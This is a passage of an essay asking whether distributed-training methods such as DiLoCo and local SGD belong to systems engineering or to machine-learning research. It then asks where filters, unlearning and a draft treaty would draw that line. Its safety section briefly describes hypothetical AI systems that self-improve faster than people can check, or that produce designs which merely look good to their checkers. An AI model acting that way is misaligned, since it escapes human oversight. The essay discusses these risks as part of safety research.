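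Three different optimisers failed in much the same way, so Foreman blamed the 16-bit number format, which was inadequate for such a wide model, rather than a badly chosen learning rate. The remedies were to raise the learning rate more slowly at the start and to cap the size of the gradient. Someone who knows number formats could have found the cause, but choosing the remedies takes experience with training. A short test of learning rates was also misleading, because mano looked safest in it but then failed first.

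Engineers can narrow down such problems before they call a machine-learning researcher. In reinforcement learning, small numerical differences between the program that trains the model and the one that generates the answers can look like the effect of a new algorithm. *TorchTitan Update* (Simpson, 2026) describes a mode in which both programs compute bit-for-bit identical probabilities, which rules out this explanation. Engineers can also replay the record that Decoupled DiLoCo keeps of every exchange. If the replay gives a different result, some machine or program has made an error, but if it gives the same bad model, the cause is more likely to be the method, its settings or the data.

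### Who wrote the papers

Decoupled DiLoCo's contributors cross all the boundaries in the table. The leads include Douillard and Charles, who developed DiLoCo and its scaling laws. Woodworth, who proved lower bounds for local SGD, is a core contributor. The advisers include McMahan, who introduced federated averaging, and Dean, who led the work on Downpour SGD.

Subject labels overlap too. The arXiv server, where researchers post most of these papers, has separate categories for machine learning, optimisation and distributed computing. Authors choose a main category and can add others, and *HOGWILD!* appears under both optimisation and machine learning.

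Joint papers are weak evidence that the fields have merged, because they show that a group pooled its knowledge but not that each member needed all of it. A paper's subject categories mainly show its intended readers. How a company divides the work is more informative. Meta kept systems engineering and machine-learning research separate when Li and colleagues sped up its largest training runs, which meant ruling out every approximate method.

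### Methods from a library, settings from a table

Running a published recipe is the job that an engineer can most plausibly do without machine-learning knowledge, since much of the work is already done. PyTorch is a widely used library for training models. Its add-on torchft, which keeps runs going when machines fail, includes both local SGD and DiLoCo. In *Semi synchronous training in combination using TorchFT*, Huang, Rice and Huang show that a programmer only has to wrap the existing training loop in one command and set the interval between synchronisations, which is 40 steps in their example.

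The scaling laws of Charles and colleagues give the inner learning rate and batch size for a model of a given size. Fitting the laws took a large grid of training runs, but anyone can use the resulting formulas.

For exact methods, software can also check the engineer's work. PyTorch's *SPMD types in TorchTitan* (2026) describes a checker that tests whether each exchange in a program fits the way the data are divided. It can simulate a multi-GPU program on a single device, so a programmer can find many mistakes before renting a cluster. PyTorch's developers also verified that a new way of dividing models gives bit-for-bit the same results as the old one, a check that doesn't require anyone to judge a model's quality.

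Approximate methods come with fewer assurances. The April 2026 version of torchft still labels local SGD and DiLoCo "currently experimental". From systems measurements on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues report that the software used the hardware about as well as before, and that DiLoCo needed 4% more memory. They call the effect of the interval between synchronisations on total training time "an open area of research".

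Ready-made settings can also be wrong for a particular run. The documentation of Forgather, a small open-source library, has an example with three workers that uses an outer learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9. Douillard and colleagues chose that rate and momentum in 2023 with eight workers, and the best outer rate depends on the number of workers. A run with the copied values would probably work, and its owner would be unlikely to notice if a different rate would have given a slightly better result.

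### A number in place of understanding

A program that measures the run itself and adjusts the settings would avoid this problem. *Pollux* (Qiao, Choe and colleagues, 2020) does this for batch size, using a quantity called the gradient noise scale. It is also a scheduler, which divides a cluster's GPUs among many training jobs.

For plain SGD, the noise scale φ is the variance of single-example gradients, added up over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. In a batch of M examples, averaging reduces the noise to φ/M relative to the signal. The number of steps needed for a given amount of progress is then proportional to 1 + φ/M. Multiplying by M gives the number of examples, which is proportional to M + φ. Compared with a starting batch M₀, each example in a batch of M therefore contributes

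efficiency = (φ + M₀) / (φ + M).

Pollux multiplies this efficiency by the number of examples processed per second and picks the batch size that gives the highest product. Qiao and colleagues call the product goodput, though elsewhere the word usually means the share of time spent on useful steps.

An engineer can estimate φ from gradients the workers already compute, without knowing what the model is for. Let V be the variance of the gradient across single examples and G the squared length of the true gradient. If each of four workers averages 8 examples, the squared length of one worker's gradient is V/8 + G on average, and that of the mean of all four is V/32 + G. Suppose the program measures 101 and 26. The difference, 75, equals 3V/32, so V is 800, G is 1 and φ = V/G is 800.

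We can apply the formula to the two-site example, in which a batch of 4 million tokens left the machines idle most of the time. If φ equals the critical batch size estimated for that run, 4.7 million tokens, a batch of 16 million has an efficiency of 8.7/20.7, or 42%. The run would need 476 billion tokens instead of 200 billion, but it would process them four times as fast, so it would take 5.5 days instead of 9.3. Without the formula, we could only say that the larger batch would take between 2.3 and 9.3 days.

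In tests on 64 GPUs, Pollux cut the average time to finish a job by 37 to 50% compared with rival schedulers, even when the researchers had tuned the jobs for those schedulers. The best quality a model reached varied by at most 1% between batch sizes, except in a speech task, where it varied by 4%. The noise scale measured at one batch size also predicted efficiency at batch sizes the job had never used. AdaptDL, the open-source version, offers all this "without requiring manual effort".

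The user still has to choose the starting batch size and learning rate, and a rule for raising the learning rate as the batch grows. Where that rule stops working, the user may also have to set a maximum batch size. Qiao and colleagues write that a batch up to 32 times larger works well in most cases, so someone has to recognise the cases where it doesn't.

In *Shockwave*, Zheng, Pan and colleagues found a case where Pollux's batch sizes reduced accuracy. They trained a small image classifier on two GPUs, starting with 32 images per batch. Pollux raised the batch to 64 after one pass through the data, to 314 after two, and eventually to 1,682. Training was five times as fast, but accuracy fell by 2 to 3%. They traced the drop to the large batches in the first 30 passes.

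Experts devised a rule that enlarged the batch only after 20 passes over the data and kept its size fixed around every drop in the learning rate. It made training three times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy. But the rule was specific to that model and dataset, and a larger image classifier needed a different one. Zheng and colleagues also found a type of recommendation model for which Pollux's efficiency measure was wrong. They concluded that schedulers should let users choose the batch size.

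Pollux shows that a measurement can replace much of the judgement behind one decision, as long as somebody knows when to distrust it. No comparable measurement exists for choosing H. The formulas for local SGD contain constants that nobody knows for a large model. One candidate, the distance between the workers' models, is easy to measure, but in Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues' experiments it did not predict which model would turn out best.

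### An old habit in high-performance computing

Specialists in high-performance computing have a more basic objection to the idea that approximate methods belong to machine-learning research. They have changed algorithms to save communication for more than fifty years, sometimes at the risk that a calculation would no longer converge, and they did so as computing specialists, not as physicists. Using local steps and stale gradients could be the same kind of work.

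The oldest example is asynchronous relaxation. Many scientific programs solve a large set of equations by updating each unknown from the current values of the others, again and again. On many machines, each one can update its own unknowns with whatever values it last received, without waiting. Suppose two workers look after one unknown each, and the errors x and y in their values follow the rule

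x ← 0.6x − 0.6y

y ← 0.6x + 0.6y.

If the workers exchange values after every update, errors of (1, 1) become (0, 1.2) and then (−0.72, 0.72), shrinking in length by 15% each time. If each worker instead updates many times between exchanges, using the other's old value, x settles at −1.5 times the old y, and y settles at 1.5 times the old x. The errors then grow by half at every exchange, and the calculation diverges.

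In 1969 Chazan and Miranker proved a condition under which this cannot happen. Let B be the matrix of coefficients in the rule. Its spectral radius is the factor by which each repeated multiplication by B eventually stretches or shrinks a vector. Updating in lockstep converges whenever this radius is below 1. Updating in any order, with any bounded delay, is certain to converge only if the radius is still below 1 after every coefficient in B is replaced by its absolute value. In the example, the radius is 0.85 before this replacement and 1.2 after it.

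An engineer can often check this condition by looking at the equations, since it holds whenever the absolute values in each row add up to less than 1. With 0.4 in place of 0.6, they would add up to 0.8, and the errors would shrink by a third at each exchange even with many local updates. The condition always holds in the standard equations for steady heat flow.

Communication-avoiding Krylov methods carry a different risk. A Krylov method solves Ax = b, where A is a large matrix, by combining the vectors b, Ab, A²b and so on. The usual versions need at least one all-reduce per step to compute dot products. A communication-avoiding version first computes several of these vectors, say five, and then computes all their dot products with a single all-reduce. Both versions would give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can make their answers differ.

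Computers round numbers, which matters here because the vectors become more and more alike. Suppose A multiplies the first entry of a vector by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. Applying A repeatedly to (1, 1) gives (10, 1), (100, 1) and (1000, 1). Scaled so that the first entry is 1, the last two are (1, 0.01) and (1, 0.001). Their dot product with each other is 1.00001, and their dot products with themselves are 1.0001 and 1.000001. A computer that keeps three significant digits stores all three as 1.00, as it would if the vectors were identical. Real computers keep about 16 digits, so the method can take more steps before it becomes unstable. Specialists have since found combinations of the vectors that are less sensitive to rounding, which allow longer intervals between exchanges.

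These examples closely resemble local SGD and asynchronous training. In each case, someone reduces communication, finds that convergence is no longer guaranteed, and uses theorems and experiments to work out how far the reduction can go. So changing an algorithm in a way that might stop it converging is not in itself machine-learning research.

### Is a residual different from a test score?

The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking the result. Whatever shortcuts a program took to solve Ax = b, an engineer can multiply the answer by A and subtract the result from b. What is left is the residual, and it is zero if the answer is exact. A small residual also limits the error:

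relative error ≤ κ × relative residual,

where κ is the condition number of A. If κ is 1,000 and the relative residual is 10⁻⁸, the answer is accurate to at least one part in 100,000. The check costs one multiplication, and an engineer who doesn't like the outcome can continue with a safer method.

Training has no such check for approximate methods. Measuring the loss on fresh text is quick, but we can't judge a loss of 2.153 without knowing what ordinary training would have reached. Google DeepMind's (2026) summary of Decoupled DiLoCo gives an average test score of 64.1%, against 64.4% for data-parallel training. The team had to train both models to measure this gap.

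Theory can't fill the gap the way Chazan and Miranker's theorem does. Near a minimum, gradient descent follows a rule much like theirs, but for a model with 10 billion parameters, the matrix in that rule has 10²⁰ entries, which also change during training. The failed correction for stale gradients shows the same limitation on a smaller scale.

Still, the residual is a limited test. How large an error a given residual allows depends on κ, which can be hard to estimate. Many Krylov programs save time by updating a running value of the residual instead of recomputing it, and in communication-avoiding versions this value can keep falling after the true residual has stopped. More importantly, a residual only shows whether a program has solved its equations, while users of a simulation want to know whether its predictions are right. When the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts moved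 its forecasts from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers in 2021, it judged the change by whether the forecasts remained as good, much as machine-learning researchers judge a model trained with fewer bits.

Scaling laws could one day provide something like a residual. If a formula predicted the loss of ordinary training to within 0.1%, an engineer could subtract the prediction from the measured loss to see whether a method that communicates less had made training worse. The predictions of Charles and colleagues are not yet precise enough for this, and a model with an acceptable loss could still be worse at one ability.

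Training is fundamentally different from solving linear equations, because no equation defines the right model. Its difference from scientific computing as a whole is one of degree. Weather forecasters also judge approximations by results, but for decades they have been able to compare each forecast with the weather a few days later. Developers of language models have less experience to draw on, and a fair comparison at full size can take as much computing as the original run.

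Weather centres employ computing specialists and meteorologists for different jobs, and tests of the forecasts link their work. An AI company could do the same. Its researchers would supply a baseline, a set of tests and the largest acceptable drop in each score, and its engineers would look for the fastest method that passes. The engineers could run published recipes, and even try variations, without knowing why one works better than another. But if they try twenty values of H, the number of local steps between synchronisations, and compare the scores, they learn how much drift the model tolerates. That is empirical machine-learning knowledge, even if their job is to speed up the network.

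## Drawing the line in restricted AI systems and in research rules

Inside a company, the boundary between systems engineering and machine-learning research can stay vague because colleagues can settle awkward cases as they come up. Developers who want to keep a subject out of an AI system's training data have to classify every text before training starts, and lawmakers who want to restrict some research need wording that thousands of people can follow. Both groups have to decide whether distributed training counts as systems engineering or machine-learning research.

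### Systems that know one field

One proposal for safer AI is to build a system that is very capable in a technical field, such as scientific computing, but knows little about how to build AI. This is meant to limit self-improvement, since a system that understands training could help produce a more capable successor, which could do the same again, perhaps faster than people could check the results.

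Two earlier texts also propose limiting what an AI system knows, but they want to limit its knowledge of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of a system that designs a city's public transport. A system that has learned what people tend to approve of may produce a design that merely looks good to those who check it, so a design that looks good is more likely to be good if the system lacks this knowledge. They also expect software faults to do less harm in a system that knows too little psychology to manipulate anyone. They admit that keeping knowledge of people out of a system is difficult, because even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. They make no claim about machine-learning knowledge.

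*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI. Its developers would train it only on abstract problems from science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it considers nothing else. The description doesn't exclude machine learning, which is a branch of science and engineering, so a STEM AI could be excellent at designing training algorithms.

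Hubinger does warn that a model confined to its subject could still create other models that are not confined, and that the technology it produced might make advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer. Both could be reasons to withhold machine-learning knowledge, but Hubinger doesn't propose that. Hubinger instead suggests preventing the model from developing any goal-directed search of its own, or making sure that such a search never looks beyond the immediate task.

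Hubinger also points out that a STEM AI couldn't help with research on making AI safe, because that requires thinking about people. A system without machine-learning knowledge couldn't help either, because it wouldn't understand the systems it was supposed to make safe.

### Three places for the line

Suppose a developer has decided to withhold the core of machine-learning research, such as how to design a model or choose its data, and now has to classify distributed training. The table compares three options for an assistant meant to help with scientific computing.

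| What the developer withholds | What the assistant loses | What a capable system could rebuild | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on distributed training | Much of its own subject, if the filter is broad | All exact methods and the main ideas of the approximate ones | Settings that work for real models |
| Approximate methods only | Very little | The main ideas of these methods | Which variants work, and how far one can push them |
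| Empirical results and recipes only | The ability to advise people on their training runs | The settings, if it can run experiments | The settings, if it can't |

Withholding everything fails because the exact methods are hard to tell apart from ordinary scientific computing. A weather model needs a ring all-reduce as much as a language model does, so an assistant without such methods couldn't do its job. If a filter removed only texts about training, the assistant would still know about rings, trees, overlap and hierarchical exchanges, and could rebuild data-parallel training from them with only simple arithmetic.

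Approximate methods are easier to identify because they change the update, and a scientific-computing assistant would lose little if its training data left them out. But the data would still include close relatives of these methods, such as asynchronous relaxation and Nesterov momentum, which is in optimisation textbooks. Another is compensated summation, which Kahan described in 1965. It keeps what rounding removed from a sum and adds it back at the next addition, much as error feedback does. The data would also include domain decomposition, in which each machine solves the equations for its own region several steps at a time and then exchanges the values at the borders.

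A capable system could plausibly combine these ideas into something like DiLoCo with error feedback, but it is hard to judge from history how easily it could do so. Asynchronous relaxation dates from the 1960s, error feedback for gradients from 2014 and DiLoCo from 2023. The long gaps could mean that the combination is difficult, or that nobody needed it until models outgrew a single data centre.

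A system working from theory alone would also make mistakes. It might send random entries instead of the largest ones because a convergence theorem favours random selection, or spend effort on a Taylor correction for stale gradients that turns out to be negligible. It also could not determine how few bits per number are enough.

Such facts are what the last option withholds, and it costs the assistant the least. It would be of little use to the supercomputer users whom Foreman teaches to train language models, but it could still write and speed up simulations. The weakness is that anyone with GPUs can measure the missing numbers again. In the DiLoCo scaling study, the smallest model had 35 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens for each of them. One such run takes

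6 × 35 million × 700 million ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations,

or about six minutes on one GPU from the two-site example. A hundred runs, enough for a coarse search over several settings, would take ten hours. Models this small exaggerate the damage from local steps, so the system would also need some larger runs, and one with 2.4 billion parameters would occupy the same GPU for 20 days. That is a modest amount of computing for an assistant that works on a supercomputer. Withholding results therefore achieves something only if the developer also controls which programs the assistant runs.

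The line is also hard to draw in practice because many papers mix the kinds of knowledge that a developer would want to separate. Khaled, Kale and colleagues, for example, prove theorems about outer optimisers and then train language models to test them. A filter that works on whole documents has to keep both the proofs and the results or discard both.

### What filtering experiments have found

Filters can work on individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from a model's knowledge while keeping biology, a problem similar to removing machine learning while keeping optimisation. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. The training program ignored the model's predictions for those tokens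 and, in one version, also hid the tokens from the model.

They expressed the effect as a compute slowdown, meaning how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown grew with the size of the model. For the largest model, it was more than 7,000-fold when they hid single tokens and about 30-fold when they removed whole documents. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the size of the model, a 7,000-fold slowdown means the filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with about 20 million. The filtered model did little better than guessing on two medical exams, but its scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall.

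O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well such ignorance lasts. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving out biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. A list of suspicious terms flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training, and the strictest filter removed them all. A milder filter used a classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology, to restore harmless documents in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

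The filtered models knew much less about the withheld subject and did as well as before on everything else that O'Brien and colleagues measured. They also substantially resisted learning the subject later, through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material. This resistance was more than ten times that of earlier safeguards, which act on a model that has already learned the subject.

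The filtered models could still use the withheld information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. This matters for distributed training because DiLoCo's recipe would easily fit in a prompt. Its update takes two lines, and its usual settings fit in one more. A developer who withholds such recipes would therefore also have to keep them out of the assistant's search results.

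Many of the test questions in *Deep Ignorance* concern facts that nobody could work out by reasoning alone, such as which mutations appeared in an experiment with bird flu. The sizes of gradients in language models and the bit width at which training fails are similar facts, so the study gives some reason to expect that a filter could remove them. It gives much less reason to expect this of error feedback, which a good mathematician could reinvent. The models in both studies were also far too small to reinvent much.

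A model may also learn a restricted subject from traces that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. But Mohri studied low-quality text rather than a forbidden subject, and Rathi and Radford found that their filter became more effective as models grew. Neither study included models close in size to today's best.

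Developers could instead train a model on everything and then make it forget some of it, which researchers call machine unlearning. They would still have to draw a line. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that every unlearning method needs somebody to identify the knowledge first and collect examples of it. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering withstood later fine-tuning ten times better than a leading unlearning method.

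The closest experiment to this case is in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used a keyword list to remove documents that discuss AI systems. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and the resulting models had comparable scores on general tests. The purpose was to learn how such discussion affects a model's alignment, not whether the model could still do machine-learning research. No published study appears to have withheld knowledge of machine-learning research and measured the effect.

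### A direct test

Experiments with AI agents that design training algorithms can't fill this gap, because an agent built on an ordinary language model has already read about AdamW and DiLoCo. But these experiments do provide ready-made tasks. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates problems in which an agent must improve one part of a machine-learning program while the rest stays fixed. In one family of tasks, the agent may rewrite only the loss function for unlearning, with a choice of three datasets and 13 open models. A researcher could set up distributed training the same way, letting the agent rewrite only the rule for combining the workers' changes.

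A direct test would need five versions of one model, each trained from scratch. One would see all the data, three would each have a filter for one of the proposed lines, and the fifth would lose an equal number of randomly chosen scientific tokens. The fifth version shows how much of any decline comes simply from having less scientific text. The researchers would then give all five the same four tasks:

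1. Speed up a weather simulation and a solver for linear equations. This measures what the assistant has lost.
2. Answer questions about published results, such as how many bits per number are enough. This checks that the filter worked.
3. Design a scheme for many machines that minimise a sum of functions over a slow link, in a problem that never mentions training. This measures how much the system can rebuild from theory.
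4. Train a small language model on eight workers with a fixed communication budget, after 0, 10 or 1,000 GPU-hours of experiments.

The last task would produce the most useful number because it would measure how many GPU-hours a filtered model needs to catch up with the unfiltered one. Withholding recipes is hardly worth the trouble if ten GPU-hours are enough. But if even a thousand are too few, a large amount of experimenting can't replace the published literature, and a filter could slow a system down considerably.

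The main obstacle is the size of the model needed. Rathi and Radford had to switch to educational web pages because even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary ones. Inventing an algorithm takes a much stronger model, and five training runs of that size would be very expensive. The training texts could be filtered by date, which takes less compute than using a classifier. Texts from before 2014 include asynchronous relaxation, Nesterov's method and *HOGWILD!*, but neither error feedback for gradients nor DiLoCo. Training a model only on these texts would show whether the later ideas follow easily from the earlier ones, although the model would have much less to learn from.

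### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that has to deal with the same boundary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The two-site example, with 1.2 × 10²² operations, would need approval.

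Article VIII of their draft restricts research, with separate items for better methods of training general-purpose AI, distributed or decentralised training methods, chip manufacture, and chip design. The item on distributed training covers only methods that "would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and methods designed to get around the limits on computation.

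Scher and colleagues list some distributed methods separately from improved training methods because they have a different reason for stopping each. Improved training methods make AI more capable. By an estimate they cite, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. The distributed methods are a problem because the treaty relies on inspectors who know where the chips are, and dangerous training is much harder to prevent when the chips are spread over many small clusters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise lists distributed training and more efficient algorithms as separate threats to rules based on computing power.

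A broader version of the treaty, *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on the same danger, restricts "distributed or decentralized training methods" whether or not they make unmonitored training possible. Read literally, that could include a faster all-reduce inside one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* explains that "distributed" used to mean training on several GPUs, which is now how every large language model is trained. The paper proposes using "distributed" for training across distant sites under one coordinator, and "decentralised" for community projects without one. Under those definitions, the treaty's wording would not cover ordinary clusters.

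The narrower wording draws the line by what a method makes possible, which matches none of the three lines for restricted AI systems. Meta's exact methods for connecting its own buildings would fall outside it, because inspectors could monitor the buildings. DiLoCo over the internet would probably fall inside. Decoupled DiLoCo is harder to place because its protection against failures is useful in a monitored data centre, but the method also works between distant regions.

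Scher and colleagues leave such cases to a Research Controls division. It would answer researchers' questions, sort restricted work into "controlled" research that governments monitor and "banned" research that they prevent, and update the definitions as technology changes. A US agency already does this for nuclear secrets. The draft exempts research on particular applications, including climate modelling and scientific discovery, so most work on communication in scientific computing should remain unrestricted. Officials can decide case by case and correct mistakes later, whereas a developer who filters too much or too little training data can't easily fix that once the model is trained.

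### Checking what researchers do

Article IX describes how governments would verify these limits. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in fields close to restricted research, explains the categories to them and penalises violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. This suits distributed training, because someone trying to send less data between the parts of a climate model could find a method that also works for language models.

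For international checks, Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on adjacent ones, and keeping records of where they are employed. They also suggest placing American and Chinese auditors in selected organisations, including those whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. *Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It website also proposes monitoring researchers' whereabouts.

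The number of people affected depends on which fields count as adjacent. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000 and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. For distributed training, the adjacent fields would also include high-performance computing and much of optimisation. The previous section's examples suggest that a useful idea could come from either field, so an agency that watched only AI researchers might miss it. Covering all these fields would mean interviewing many researchers who don't work on AI, such as those who design weather models.

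The draft also allows only approved methods in training runs between the two limits. Inspectors can compare a program with a list of these methods without judging anyone's research or understanding why the methods work. They would treat a new algorithm as a sign that somebody had done restricted research.

### The argument that no line exists

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024), who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects singling out AI. Mueller argues that what we call AI is an outgrowth of computing, made up of devices, networks, data and software. Researchers have known since the 1940s that computers might one day do what AI does, and the problems people blame on AI had already appeared with the internet and other forms of computing. Mueller concludes that "no clear line can be drawn" between governing AI and governing digital technology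 as a whole. Anyone who tried to draw one would need control over chips, networks, data and software everywhere, which would be unworkable or would concentrate power dangerously.

Mueller's group, the Internet Governance Project (IGP), applied this view to a pause in AI development after Anthropic said that having the option to slow down or pause would be good for the world. IGP's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) calls a global pause unworkable and disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system. If IGP is right, there is also less reason to build restricted AI systems.

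Published replies to Mueller are hard to find, but some evidence in the policy papers bears on the argument. There is a fairly clear line for hardware. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips differ from others in their large high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices, and that only a few companies can make them. AI training is recognisable too, at least where data centres cooperate. Ansari cites programs that identified it from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy. If one job in twenty is AI training and the program is wrong about 5% of jobs of either kind, half of the jobs it flags will be something else, though an inspector could still use the flags to decide where to look.

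Mueller's argument is stronger for research than for hardware, because an all-reduce is the same operation whatever the numbers represent. But even for research, the argument doesn't fully establish its conclusion. Governments agreed on a list of chemicals to control even though industrial chemistry and chemical weapons share many ingredients. A rule with a somewhat arbitrary boundary can work if people know where the boundary is and somebody can decide the difficult cases. Two bodies of knowledge can also differ despite having common origins. If training were only distributed computing, network measurements would have been enough to set Decoupled DiLoCo's grace window, but they weren't.
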